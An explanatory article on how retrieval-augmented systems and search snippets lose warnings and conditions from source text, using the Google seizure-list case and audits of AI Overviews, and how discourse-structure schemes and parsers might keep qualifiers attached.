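# Discourse structure as a safeguard against harmful out-of-context answers in retrieval-augmented systems

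## How a passage becomes harmful when its context is lost

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages fetched from a document collection or the web. Search engines and many medical, legal and customer-service assistants use RAG because the passages supply facts the model may lack and let readers check the answer. But the passages are usually fragments of longer documents, and a fragment's meaning can change or even reverse when it stands alone. A *context-stripped output* is an answer or action that uses a fragment of a source without its *qualifier*, the warning, condition, negation or rebuttal that limited or condemned the fragment in the original text. Linguists call the connections between parts of a text *discourse relations* (contrast, condition, evidence and so on), and some researchers have built these relations into RAG systems. Better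 answers on average would not by themselves show that these systems produce fewer harmful outputs.

### The seizure list

In a well-known case from 2021, people who searched Google for what to do after a seizure saw a list of four actions at the top of the page: hold the person down or try to stop their movements, put something in their mouth, give mouth-to-mouth breathing during the seizure, and give food or water before they are alert again. All four are dangerous or useless. The list came from a University of Utah hospital page, which had published it as things *not* to do. The words "do not" appeared only once, above the list, and Google's excerpt began below them.

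The excerpt was a *featured snippet*, text that Google copies from a web page and displays above the ordinary results. Google explains in its help pages that it shows snippets when it thinks people want an answer that fits in a short excerpt from a website, and that it picks them by how well they answer the question. The choice was defensible by that standard, because the hospital was a reputable source, the list was on the right subject, and Google copied the text accurately.

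Whether a copied line keeps its prohibition depends on how the page is written. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes the same four prohibitions as the Utah page, but every item in CDC's *First Aid for Seizures* begins with "Don't", so any line copied alone would keep its negation. On the Utah page, the prohibition was in one heading that applied to the whole list, and a discourse tree would have to record that link. Running prose carries a similar risk when a belief and its rejection are in different sentences. In an older piece of seizure advice, not the page behind the snippet, University of Utah Health (2013) has a speaker repeat the common belief that a bystander must put a wallet in the person's mouth. The speaker then says "Don't do it!" and explains that an object could slip into the airway and block it. Quartz described an earlier, similar error on a harmless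 subject. The journalist Tom Scocca wrote an article disputing the short cooking times that recipes give for caramelized onions, and Google's snippet drew on that article to give the short time.

In August 2022 Google announced two changes to featured snippets. It added a consensus check, which compares the words that a snippet shows in large type with other pages that Google rates highly, and it improved its detection of questions with a false premise, such as "When did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln?" Google said that it now showed snippets for such questions 40% less often. In *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln*, Adi Robertson of The Verge reported that Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, acknowledged that neither change would help with the seizure problem. Nayak said that problem was about "making sure that our underlying algorithms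 appropriately extract enough of the context". Many medical pages name the same four actions, so a consensus check that registered the actions but missed the negation would find plenty of agreement.

### How retrieved text reaches an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG system splits each document into *chunks*, often a few hundred tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and indexes them. For the index, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. Many systems also keep a keyword index.

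The *retriever* converts the question into a vector *q* by the same method and scores each chunk by the cosine of the angle between *q* and the chunk's vector *c*, (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| |*c*|). The few highest-scoring chunks and the question go into one prompt for the *generator*, a language model that writes the answer, usually with citations.

Splitting alone can separate a warning from what it warns about. Suppose the system cuts the text every *L* tokens, with no overlap between chunks, and the cuts fall at random relative to the content. If a heading is *d* tokens before a list item, and *d* is smaller than *L*, a cut falls between them with probability *d*/*L*. With 300-token chunks and a heading 60 tokens before the item, the probability is one in five. The retriever may then miss the warning, because the chunk with the list items closely matches a question about seizures, while the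 chunk that ends in "Do not" may be mostly about something else and rank too low. Similarity scores also do not reliably reflect negation, since embedding models often place a sentence and its opposite close together.

To produce a featured snippet, a search system finds a span of text and copies it. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that now appear above many search results, are instead written by a generator. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes them as the output of a custom Gemini model that works with Google's ranking system, and classes them as closer to RAG than to a chatbot answering from memory.

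An *agent* is a language model that takes actions through tools over several steps. It might search, open a page, run a command from that page, look at the result and search again. It therefore retrieves text many times in one task, and text from an early step can influence a much later one. The person who asked may also never see the text. Someone who reads strange first-aid advice can click through to the hospital's page and find the heading. But if an agent runs a command taken from a list of commands never to run, it may do damage before anyone checks the original page.

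### Three points of failure

The qualifier can be lost before the generator starts, as happened with the seizure list, although there an extractor lost it rather than a chunk retriever. The lost qualifier could be a heading, a condition two paragraphs earlier, a footnote, or a closing paragraph that rejects everything above it. It could also be in another document, such as a later correction, in which case no analysis of the original page will recover it.

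Even when retrieval succeeds, the generator can also drop the qualifier or reverse the statement. Xu and colleagues report a possible example. An AI Overview described Artemis II, NASA's 2026 crewed flight, as a mission that orbits the Moon. The cited text said that the spacecraft would not land on the Moon "or even go into lunar orbit" but would loop around it. However, Xu and colleagues compared the overview with the full text of the cited pages, and outsiders cannot see which parts of those pages Gemini received. The generator may have contradicted the sentence, or the retriever may never have supplied it. Telling these apart requires a record of the retrieved passages, which public audits of commercial search do not have.

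Finally, the harmful content may come from the model's own knowledge, with the retrieved text mostly just setting the topic. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give the example of a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview's advice was to keep the child awake, an instruction that appeared in none of the pages it cited. The same audit graded overviews on thousands of health questions and found no relationship between how well an overview's statements matched its citations and how accurate and complete it was by physicians' criteria (a rank correlation of .01). Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them, 40.4% against 39.2% of the available points. Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations: the online sources may be outdated or depart from medical consensus, Gemini may rely more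 on what it learned in training than on the pages, or it may write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, which would require comparing Gemini's advice with and without retrieval.

Discourse structure could plausibly help when a source contains a qualifier that the system loses before it produces an answer. If a parser has recorded that a heading governs four list items, or that one sentence rebuts another, the retriever can fetch both parts together. The generator can also receive the relation along with the text, so it doesn't have to infer from position alone that the heading labels the items as mistakes. Neither step guarantees a safe answer, since a model can still produce something harmful with the warning in its prompt.

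When content comes from the model's own knowledge, there is no lost source context to restore. The instruction to keep the child awake did not appear in the cited pages, so even an accurate parse of those pages would contain no node for it and no qualifier attached to it. A system could compare the finished answer with the sources and delete whatever lacks support. This check is useful but doesn't require a theory of discourse. If Agnoli and colleagues' second explanation is right for a large share of health answers, better handling of sources can achieve correspondingly less.

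### Ordinary and harmful requests

The person who asked about seizures wanted to help someone. In an *ordinary request* like this, the user wants safe help and the qualifier is part of the correct answer, so restoring the context removes the harm. In a *harmful request*, the user wants the dangerous content itself, and restoring the context may not help. For example, a safety leaflet might tell readers never to combine two cleaning products because together they give off a toxic gas. A cleaner who asks which products work well together needs the word "never", but someone who wants to make the gas learns how even when the warning is quoted in full.

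Ordinary and harmful requests call for different measurements. Researchers can test an answer to an ordinary request by checking whether it preserves the limits that the source placed on its advice. For harmful requests, the test is whether the system withholds usable content. An answer can represent its source perfectly and still fail this second test, so a method's good score on the first is not evidence that it will do well on the second. The audits of Google's answers all concern everyday searches and health questions, so any findings about lost context apply to ordinary requests.

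### How often answers depart from their sources

Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries in 19 subject categories, about half of them on sports. AI Overviews appeared for 7,583. The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the overviews into single factual claims and check each claim against the text of all the pages the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. Two human annotators rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each of the five labels, and agreed with 98.

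The unsupported claims fall into three groups. Of all claims, 7.0% appeared on no cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed. Xu and colleagues call the first group "omitted", meaning that the overview added a claim absent from its sources, not that it left out a warning they contained. Some of these claims may be correct. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, and if those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the overall rate of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between when Google wrote the overview and when the researchers fetched the page.

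The 11.0% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often context is lost. The procedure takes the claims in the overview and looks for support in the source. A reversed prohibition would count as a contradiction, so it would be included in the 2.7%, along with wrong dates and numbers. But a warning that the overview omits produces no claim to check. Advice that the source gives only under a condition might even pass as supported when the overview drops the condition, because the source contains the words of the advice.

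Health had the highest share of supported claims of any category in this audit, at 94.8%, though that figure comes from only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues found much less support. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and used a classifier to compare the overviews' statements with the specific pages cited for them. After a correction for the classifier's strictness, an estimated 56.7% of the cited statements it could check were supported, with an uncertainty range of 45.3% to 68.6%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. The questions were longer and more complex than trending searches, averaging 44 words, and the checking was stricter, since Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited. These differences probably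 account for much of the gap, but the true rate for health answers remains quite uncertain.

For 2,065 of the overviews in this audit, physicians had named in advance at least one specific claim that would be inaccurate or potentially harmful, and 22.2% of those overviews made such a claim. The overviews also earned only 21.6% of the points for completeness, a category that includes caveats and symptoms that should send a patient to a doctor. That figure does not measure how many warnings were lost from the sources, because the graders compared each overview with what a physician would want in it, not with the cited pages. An overview lost points for a missing caveat even if no source had contained one.

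eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* (2026) reported in January that Google had withdrawn several health-related AI Overviews after a Guardian investigation. Ha's *Google removes AI Overviews for certain medical queries* quotes Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, who welcomed the removal but objected that it was "nit-picking a single search result". Eight months later, Agnoli and colleagues still received an overview for 96.4% of their health questions.

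### Counting missing safeguards

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 searches on pregnancy and baby care in April 2025 and had human coders check the results for safeguards. Only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of featured snippets advised the reader to consult a health professional. This advice is a general caution rather than a qualifier taken from a source, and the study did not examine whether the source pages contained it. Some questions, such as when babies start to smile, do not need the advice, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that no standard exists for which ones do.

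In the same study, an AI Overview and a featured snippet appeared together on 322 result pages, and the two conflicted in 32.3% of these pairs. The figure rose to 40.7% when the coders compared only the passages that Google had highlighted within each answer. Most of the conflicts were over numbers, such as ages or durations. A smaller group, 11.8% of full answers and 14.9% of highlighted passages, included differences in preconditions, such as an age limit or an allergy, and in the stated severity of a risk. Dropped conditions would produce conflicts of this kind, but so would two sources that disagree, and the study did not trace the conflicts back to the source pages.

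An older and much smaller audit comes closest to measuring lost context. In the winter of 2022–23, Birkun and Gautam, in *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*, searched for help with five emergencies and collected 27 different answers that Google had extracted from web pages and shown in featured snippets or the "People also ask" box. They scored both the answers and their source articles against the same checklist, based on international Red Cross guidelines. The six answers about seizures can be compared with their source articles to see what survived extraction. The counts include only instructions that fully met the guideline.

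| Instruction for a seizure | Source articles (of 6) | Extracted answers (of 6) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Do not force anything between the teeth | 5 | 1 |
| Do not restrain the person | 3 | 1 |
| Avoid moving the person unless they are in immediate danger | 2 | 0 |
| Call emergency services if needed | 6 | 0 |
| Loosen tight clothing around the neck | 5 | 3 |
| Put soft padding under the head | 4 | 4 |
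| Move dangerous objects away | 3 | 2 |
| Lay the person down | 2 | 2 |
| Remove eyeglasses | 2 | 1 |

The three prohibitions appear ten times in the source articles and twice in the extracted answers. The five protective actions at the bottom of the table appear 16 times in the articles and 12 times in the answers. With only six answers, this difference could be due to chance or to where the prohibitions stood on the page. But it fits the explanation Birkun and Gautam propose for the general drop in quality, which is that the algorithm copies the one quotation that most resembles the query. A question about what to do would then tend to return actions to take and leave out the prohibitions.

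Even here, most of the losses are warnings that belonged next to the quoted text, whereas the Utah heading negated the text under it. An answer that recommends padding under the head is incomplete without the advice on teeth, but it is not false. The checklist for chest pain comes closer to a lost condition. One of the three extracted answers suggested aspirin, at least in part. None of them mentioned that some people should not take it, such as those with an allergy or a bleeding disorder, though one of the three source articles gave that warning in part. Birkun and Gautam's published counts do not show whether the aspirin advice came from that article.

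## Describing warnings, examples and refutations as discourse relations

To keep a warning together with the text it governs, a system needs to record the link between them. Linguists have developed several schemes for describing such links. The best known, Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), can describe conditions, examples and many refutations, but it has no relation for warnings. Its distinction between central and supporting text can also lead a system to discard the words that made a passage safe.

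### Units, nuclei and trees

RST was developed to guide programs that generate text. Around 1983, at a research institute of the University of Southern California, Bill Mann, Sandra Thompson and Christian Matthiessen found no theory of discourse detailed enough for this purpose, according to the RST site's *Intro to RST*. They built one by studying carefully edited texts. *Rhetorical Structure Theory* (Mann and Thompson, 1988) gave the theory a new set of definitions.

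An analyst first divides a text into *elementary discourse units* (EDUs), usually clauses. The analyst then uses relations to join neighboring units into larger spans, and joins those spans in the same way until one tree covers the whole text. Most relations link a *nucleus*, the span that matters more to the writer's purpose, with a *satellite* that supports it. In "The bridge is unsafe. Two of its cables have snapped", the claim about the bridge is the nucleus and the sentence about the cables is an Evidence satellite. Some relations, such as List and Contrast, are *multinuclear*, meaning they join spans of equal weight.

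A definition sets constraints on the nucleus, the satellite and their combination, and states the effect the writer intends. For Condition, the satellite must present a hypothetical or not yet real situation, the nucleus must depend on that situation coming about, and the writer must want the reader to recognize the dependence. The definition does not require the word "if", and the example of Condition in the RST site's *Relation Definitions* uses "whenever". The analyst asserts only that it is plausible that the writer found each constraint plausible, so two careful analysts can draw different trees for the same text.

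One worked example on the RST site is the abstract of an article called "Darwin as a Geologist". The title is the nucleus. A Concession satellite contains the point that people now tend to see Darwin as a biologist, and three Evidence satellites support the title: his main work on the *Beagle* was geology, he identified as a geologist, and his work contributed to the field. Readers infer that these facts are evidence, since the abstract doesn't state it. RST researchers call such unstated content a *relational proposition*. If a retrieval system separates two related spans, it can lose the proposition that readers would have inferred from seeing them together.

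Programs that build these trees often learn from the RST Discourse Treebank, 385 *Wall Street Journal* articles that annotators analyzed by hand. Carlson and Marcu's *Discourse Tagging Reference Manual* sets out the annotation rules, with 78 relations in 16 classes.

Carlson and Marcu's rules for dividing text already determine which qualifiers can be separated from what they qualify. A clause that begins with "because" or "although" becomes a separate unit, and so does "analysts estimated" when a statement of what they estimated follows. But "advised him not to talk to anybody" stays whole, since they do not split off infinitives of this kind, and a phrase such as "except gold stocks" stays with its clause. Dividing coordinated verbs is riskier because the second unit can lose a word it shares with the first. They divide "The company will shut down its plant, and dismiss several hundred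 employees" before the "and", which leaves the second unit without "will". If an annotator divided "You should not hold the person down, or put anything in their mouth" in the same way, the second unit would have no "not".

### What other schemes add

The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) starts from connectives, words such as "because", "however" and "unless". Annotators mark each connective and the two pieces of text it links, called its arguments, and give the link a sense such as Condition or Contrast. Where two neighboring sentences have no connective, they try to supply one that would fit. They do not build a tree, which is why HLT Augsburg's *Preparation and Format*, a set of annotation guidelines based partly on the PDTB, calls this annotation style "shallow". The PDTB does not rank one argument above the other, so its relations don't show which one a system could drop to shorten a passage.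 Separately from the relations, the PDTB also records who said something, and it notes when a negative in the reporting phrase, as in "denied that", applies to the reported content.

In Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT), which Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides developed, the relations between segments affect the truth conditions of a text. The speaker is committed to both sentences if one elaborates on the other, but to neither part of a conditional on its own. In a *Correction*, the later segment is incompatible with at least part of the earlier one, and the speaker stands by the later one, as in "Antibiotics cure colds. No, they don't work on viruses." An extractor that used the Correction label would not present "Antibiotics cure colds" as the writer's view, whereas a label such as Contrast would not give it enough information to rule this out. However, a person or program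 has to work out the logical content of each segment.

Amir Zeldes and colleagues extended RST in a different direction with eRST. According to GUCorpling, the site that hosts the annotation guidelines, eRST adds secondary relations that may break the tree and links each relation to the categorized words or other signals that mark it. Suppose a ten-step repair guide ends with "Cut the power before the third step". An RST tree may attach that sentence to the whole guide, since spans normally combine with their neighbors. An eRST analyst can add a direct link to the third step.

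*Argument mining*, the automatic extraction of arguments from text, uses fewer relations. The basic ones are *support*, which links a reason to a claim, and *attack*, which links an objection to the claim or to another reason. Some researchers distinguish a rebuttal, which gives grounds for thinking the claim false, from an undercutting attack, which is an objection that the reason does not support the claim. "That study had no control group" undercuts an argument for a treatment without showing that the treatment fails. Attack relations often also hold between texts, so an analyst can link a claim on one page to its refutation on another, a link that an RST tree for either page could not contain.

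### No relation for warnings

The table gives the nearest relation for six kinds of content. Where a scheme has no relation for the content itself, the cell gives the relation an annotator would probably use for a related part of the text.

| Content | RST and its Treebank | PDTB | SDRT | eRST | Argument mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | None; Motivation, Otherwise or Evaluation for the reason or verdict | None; Cause or Negative-condition for the stated harm | None; Explanation for the stated harm | None; Motivation or Evaluation | None; attack on the advice to do it |
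| Example | Elaboration; Example in the Treebank | Instantiation | Elaboration | Elaboration | Support |
| Counterexample | None; Contrast or Antithesis | Exception, or Contrast | Counterevidence | None; Contrast or Antithesis | Attack |
| Refutation | Antithesis; also Statement-Response in the Treebank | None; Contrast or Substitution | Correction | Antithesis | Attack |
| Condition | Condition, Unless | Condition, Negative-condition | Consequence | Condition | None; usually part of the claim |
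| Reported claim | None in classical RST; Attribution in the Treebank | Recorded separately from relations | Attribution, in later versions | Attribution | None; sometimes recorded as the speaker |

None of these inventories has a relation for warnings. One reason is that a warning is primarily something a writer does with a sentence, while a discourse relation holds between two pieces of text. "Do not touch the wire" is a warning even when it stands alone. Annotators instead label the text around it. If the next sentence is "It carries 400 volts", an RST analyst could label it Motivation, because it gives a reason that increases the reader's desire to perform the action in the nucleus, which here is leaving the wire alone.

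The gap is more serious when the text mentions the dangerous action and then warns against it. The RST site's list includes Motivation but no relation intended to make a reader less willing to do what the nucleus describes. Evaluation comes closest, since its satellite expresses how favorably the writer regards the nucleus, but the same label covers both "This is dangerous" and "This works well". The Otherwise relation applies when doing the action in the nucleus prevents the outcome in the satellite, as in "Turn off the gas. Otherwise the pipe may explode." It suits a warning about failing to act, but not a recipe followed by a statement that nobody should use it.

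In the Treebank, the relation for additional detail is Elaboration-additional, which Carlson and Marcu make the default when no more specific kind of elaboration fits. One of their examples is a newspaper correction, in which the nucleus gives the right amount of a tax saving and the satellite explains that Friday's edition had given it incorrectly. The label shows that the satellite adds information, but not that it corrects an error. A system that discarded elaborations as padding could also discard warnings.

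RST's set of relations is open, so researchers can add the missing Warning relation. Its definition could require that one span present an action the reader could take, that another forbid the action or name its harm, and that the writer intend to make the reader less willing to act. Training a parser to recognize the relation would be harder than defining it, because parsers learn from annotated examples and no existing RST trees carry the new label. Researchers would have to annotate warnings in the medical pages, manuals and web lists where they occur.

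The entries for refutation also need care because Antithesis has more than one definition. In classical RST, it requires that the writer favor the nucleus and that the two situations be incompatible. Carlson and Marcu require only a contrast in which one side is more central. In one of their examples, the writer says that the legality of some sales was an open question but that the disclosure was well timed, without rejecting the point about legality. An Antithesis label from a parser trained on the Treebank is therefore weak evidence that the writer rejects the satellite.

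### Keeping the nucleus and dropping the satellite

If nuclei carry the main content, a program can shorten a text by keeping them and deleting satellites. Marcu (1997) formalized the idea that some units of a text are more important than others and applied it to automatic summarization. Each span in the tree has a *promotion set*, *P*, containing the units that best represent it. For a single unit *u*, *P*(*u*) = {*u*}. For a larger span *s*, *P*(*s*) is the union of *P*(*c*) over its nuclear parts *c*. A summarizer selects the units in the promotion sets of the highest spans. For the Darwin abstract, only the title is in the top span's promotion set, and it is a fair summary.

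A related principle, *strong nuclearity*, holds that a relation between two large spans also holds between their nuclei. *Annotation Guidelines for Rhetorical Structure* recommends checking a tree by reading the nuclear units together, since they should form a summary. In one example about wilderness camping, the instruction "do not store any meat in your tent" is the nucleus and the sentences that motivate it are the satellite, so deleting the satellite would leave the instruction intact.

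In that example, the rule is safe because the warning is the main point. In the constructed sentences below, the satellite is in italics.

| Text | Relation | What remains | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Some people put a spoon between the teeth,* but you should keep the mouth clear. | Antithesis | You should keep the mouth clear. | Safe |
| *Although the drug relieves pain,* it can damage the kidneys. | Concession | It can damage the kidneys. | Safe |
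| The drug relieves pain, *although it can damage the kidneys.* | Concession | The drug relieves pain. | Warning lost |
| Do not drive *until the dizziness has passed.* | Condition | Do not drive. | Safe but too strict |
| Take the tablet *if you have no ulcer.* | Condition | Take the tablet. | Harmful to some readers |
| *Some websites claim* that honey is safe for newborns. | Attribution | Honey is safe for newborns. | Harmful |
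| *The agency denies* that the water is safe to drink. | Attribution-negative | The water is safe to drink. | Reversed |
| Some parents give honey to newborns. *This is dangerous.* | Evaluation | Some parents give honey to newborns. | Warning lost |

The two sentences about the drug contain the same facts and differ only in emphasis. Carlson and Marcu note that in some Concessions the writer's intention, not the meaning of the spans, determines which span is the nucleus. Summaries of a promotional product page and a cautious medical leaflet could therefore be opposite even if both sources contain the same information.

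The effect of dropping a condition depends on whether the nucleus permits or forbids something. A prohibition usually becomes stricter, which may be inconvenient but is seldom dangerous, but a recommendation then extends to people the writer meant to exclude. Carlson and Marcu's *deletion test* does not catch this. The test is whether the nucleus can still perform the same function in the text, perhaps more weakly, once the satellite is gone. "Take the tablet" passes because it is still an instruction.

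Attribution is the most troublesome case, because the rule always deletes the source. Carlson and Marcu make the reported content the nucleus and the reporting phrase the satellite, even when the phrase is a denial. In one of their examples, the drug company Bolar denies having swapped a brand-name product for its own during testing. Read alone, the nucleus means that Bolar made the swap. Classical RST is safer here, since it has no Attribution relation and would normally keep a unit such as "Some websites claim that honey is safe for newborns" whole. The Treebank rules also keep a report whole if it gives no source, as in "It is said that honey is safe". Naming a source therefore makes a claim easier to check, but it also lets the claim be split from its source.

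When a text pairs a statement with a reply, annotators decide case by case which is the nucleus. In one Treebank article, press reports about a Dr. Toseland's findings had alarmed people with diabetes, and two British health bodies replied that hard scientific evidence was lacking. The reply is the nucleus, so the rule would keep it. In another article, a savings and loan sued the investment bank Drexel over bonds that had lost value, and Drexel's officials answered that they had not seen the suit. Here the nucleus is the allegation. If a dangerous remedy were the nucleus and its refutation a satellite reply, the rule would keep the remedy.

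Recent retrieval systems also use this distinction. *Disco-RAG* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the nucleus as the core part and the satellite as the supplementary part, though its system also gives the generator the original text. To illustrate the need for structure, the paper uses a finding that vitamin D reduced flu only under certain conditions, such as for deficient adults in winter. If the source had put that restriction in an "if" clause, the clause would be a satellite, and "supplementary" would be a poor description of it.

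A safer rule would use the type of relation as well as nuclearity. It could keep every Condition, Attribution, Concession and Evaluation satellite attached to its nucleus, and delete only detail and background. This would fix all the harmful rows in the table. It would still depend on a parser to find the relations, and it would not help with warnings that annotators had labeled as Elaboration.

### The tree of the seizure page

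The University of Utah list that Google copied has no separate sentence of warning to keep or drop. It has two words of heading and four commands. If an analyst follows the usual practice for titles, the tree looks like this, with the wording of the items simplified:

```
Whole passage: Preparation
├── satellite:  1  Do not
└── nucleus:    List
    ├── nucleus:  2  Hold the person down or try to stop their movements
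    ├── nucleus:  3  Put something in their mouth
    ├── nucleus:  4  Give mouth-to-mouth breathing during the seizure
    └── nucleus:  5  Give food or water before they are alert again
```

Researchers added the Preparation relation to the classical set later. Its satellite comes before the nucleus and makes the reader more ready or better oriented to read it. According to the RST site, titles very commonly prepare the reader without contributing to the text. That is true of a heading such as "First aid for seizures", but "Do not" contributes the most important part of the message. The definition doesn't restrict what a Preparation satellite may contain, however, so an analyst could still give "Do not" this label. The promotion set of the whole passage would then be {2, 3, 4, 5}, and keeping only the nucleus would produce the same dangerous list as Google's snippet.

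The heading could also be the nucleus, as the title is in the Darwin abstract. Carlson and Marcu join parallel items in a List and then make the whole List the satellite of the text that introduces it. For example, they use the relation Elaboration-set-member to do this for a newspaper table of interest rates. With this analysis, the promotion set for the seizure advice becomes {1}, so only "Do not" remains. This output is useless, but it would not lead anyone to put a spoon in a patient's mouth.

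The Treebank also has a multinuclear relation, TextualOrganization, which links a title or section title to the text below it. With this relation, the promotion set is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which includes both the heading and the commands. But Carlson and Marcu explain that the relation mainly serves to hold the tree together. It does not record that the heading negates the items. The Treebank also has few examples of this use. Its annotators never applied the relation to section headings because their articles had none, and only a few articles had titles.

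One could also argue against marking any discourse relation here, because "Do not" is grammatically an unfinished clause that each item completes. Carlson and Marcu separate the text before a colon only if what follows elaborates on it, and they keep "including:" and the items after it in a single unit. If "Do not:" introduces the Utah list in the same way, the passage is one long sentence and the negation is part of its grammar. The layout makes this clear to a human reader, but a program that receives each line as a separate string loses that grammar before it looks for discourse relations.

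AdventHealth's *How To Help Someone Having a Seizure* has a similar layout with more warning words. Its heading is "What Not To Do if Someone Is Having a Seizure", the next sentence stresses the importance of knowing what not to do, and the words "Despite popular myths, you shouldn't:" introduce the list. None of these cues is repeated in the items. One item is "Offer food or water until they're fully alert and responsive". Under "you shouldn't", this means that a bystander should wait, but on its own it reads as an instruction to feed the person during exactly the period when eating and drinking are dangerous. The passage contains discourse markers, but "despite" connects the prohibition to the myths, and "until" connects food and water to the patient's recovery. The colon, line breaks and bullets, rather than a connecting word, join "you shouldn't" to the four actions.

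This is *layout structure*, and it is also the decisive link on the Utah page. A PDTB annotator would find no connective between "Do not" and "Put something in their mouth" and could not sensibly insert one, because "Do not, because put something in their mouth" is ungrammatical, as is any version with "but" or "for example". An SDRT analyst would have to read the layout to construct a logical form in which the negation applies to every item. Argument miners could record that the page attacks the advice to put something in the mouth, but only after noticing the heading. The problem is much smaller on the CDC page, where each nucleus of the List is a complete prohibition.

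An eRST analyst can come closest, because the scheme has a relation for headings and its signals include graphical ones. The analysis could record that unit 1 is the heading of units 2 to 5 and that the layout marks the connection. By strong nuclearity, the link would also extend to each item, so a system that retrieved "Put something in their mouth" could trace it back to "Do not". The system would still have to read those two words and apply them to the item, because a heading that said "Do" above a list of safe actions would have the same relation to its items.

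## How accurately parsers find these relations

People produced the trees in the last section by reading closely, but a retrieval system with thousands of documents needs a *discourse parser*, a program or prompted model that splits a text into units and predicts the relations among them. On newspaper articles, the best parsers now match the reference trees about as well as two human annotators match each other. But annotators often disagree, and the overall scores barely reflect how well parsers find the conditions and rebuttals that matter most for safety.

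### From text to tree

A parser usually starts with segmentation. This constructed sentence has four units:

(1) Some websites claim (2) that the tablet is harmless, (3) but it can cause bleeding (4) if you have an ulcer.

Parsers split text into discourse units accurately. In *Worth Their Weights?*, Gessler and Zeldes (2026) compared several families of parsers under matched conditions, and their best segmenters reached an F1 of 98.2 on the RST Discourse Treebank. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of predicted items that are right, and recall is the share of real items that the parser finds. Most remaining errors are inside sentences. Where no punctuation marks a boundary, as between "claim" and "that", smaller specialized parsers found about 93% of the boundaries and the largest models found 97 to 98%.

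Many parsers build the tree from the bottom up by *shift-reduce* parsing. The parser keeps a stack of finished pieces and a queue of units still to come. A *shift* moves the next unit from the queue to the stack. A *reduce* joins the top two pieces on the stack into a larger span, with a relation and a nucleus. A correct run on the sentence about the tablet goes like this:

1. Shift units 1 and 2.
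2. Reduce: unit 1 becomes an Attribution satellite of unit 2.
3. Shift units 3 and 4.
4. Reduce: unit 4 becomes a Condition satellite of unit 3.
5. Reduce: units 1–2 become a Contrast satellite of units 3–4.

In step 3, the parser could make a mistake by reducing as soon as unit 3 is on the stack, which would join "but it can cause bleeding" to the websites' claim before the condition arrives. Unit 4 would then attach to everything before it. Most parsers are greedy: they never revise a choice, so one early reduce affects every span built on top of it. Top-down parsers instead look for the best place to split the whole text, then split each part again until only single units remain.

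In *Can we obtain significant success in RST discourse parsing*, Maekawa, Hirao and colleagues (2024) turned each shift-reduce decision into a prompt for Llama 2, an open language model. The prompt contains the top two pieces of the stack and the next unit in the queue, and the model outputs "shift" or "reduce". After a reduce, separate prompts request the nucleus and the relation. Without further training, the model scored only 9.27 for finding spans, so they *fine-tuned* it by training it on the correct decisions for annotated texts. If the fine-tuned model outputs a relation that isn't on the list, their program substitutes Elaboration, the most common one. This keeps the tree complete, but it makes a condition or rebuttal look like optional detail. Their parser also takes several minutes per document, compared with a few seconds for a standard one, which is a drawback for a large collection.

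A simpler approach is to prompt a large model for the whole tree. Gessler and Zeldes did this in two calls, each with five annotated examples. The model marked the unit boundaries in the first call and built a tree over its own units in the second.

### How the scores work

Researchers score a parser by comparing its tree with a reference tree. Span F1 counts a predicted span as correct if the reference tree has a span with the same first and last units. Nuclearity F1 also requires the same nucleus, relation F1 requires the same span and relation, and full F1 requires the span, nucleus and relation to match. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In most tests the parser receives the reference units. A binary tree over *n* units has *n* − 1 joined spans, so both trees then have the same number of spans, and precision, recall and F1 are equal.

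Suppose the parser makes the early reduce in the sentence about the tablet:

| Reference tree | Parser's tree | What matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: Attribution, nucleus 2 | 1–2: Attribution, nucleus 2 | Everything |
| 3–4: Condition, nucleus 3 | 1–3: Contrast, nucleus 3 | Nothing |
| 1–4: Contrast, nucleus 3–4 | 1–4: Condition, nucleus 1–3 | Span only |

Two of the three spans are right, so span F1 is 66.7. Only one has the right labels, so the other three scores are 33.3.

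An older procedure, RST-Parseval, is much more lenient. It attaches labels to the parts rather than to the join, leaves out the top span, and also counts single units, which are automatically correct when they are given to the parser. Each tree then has six nodes, made up of four units and two joined spans. The parser's tree matches the reference on five of the six, labels included, so all four scores are 83.3. The full score rises from 33.3 to 83.3, even though the condition still has the wrong scope.

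A strict span score converts exactly to an RST-Parseval span score when the parser is given the units and both trees are binary. If there are *n* units and the strict score is *c*, as a fraction, the parser has *c*(*n* − 1) correct joined spans, including the top one. RST-Parseval removes the top span and adds the *n* units, all correct, for a total of 2(*n* − 1) nodes and a score of (1 + *c*)/2. A parser that found only the top span would therefore score just above 50%.

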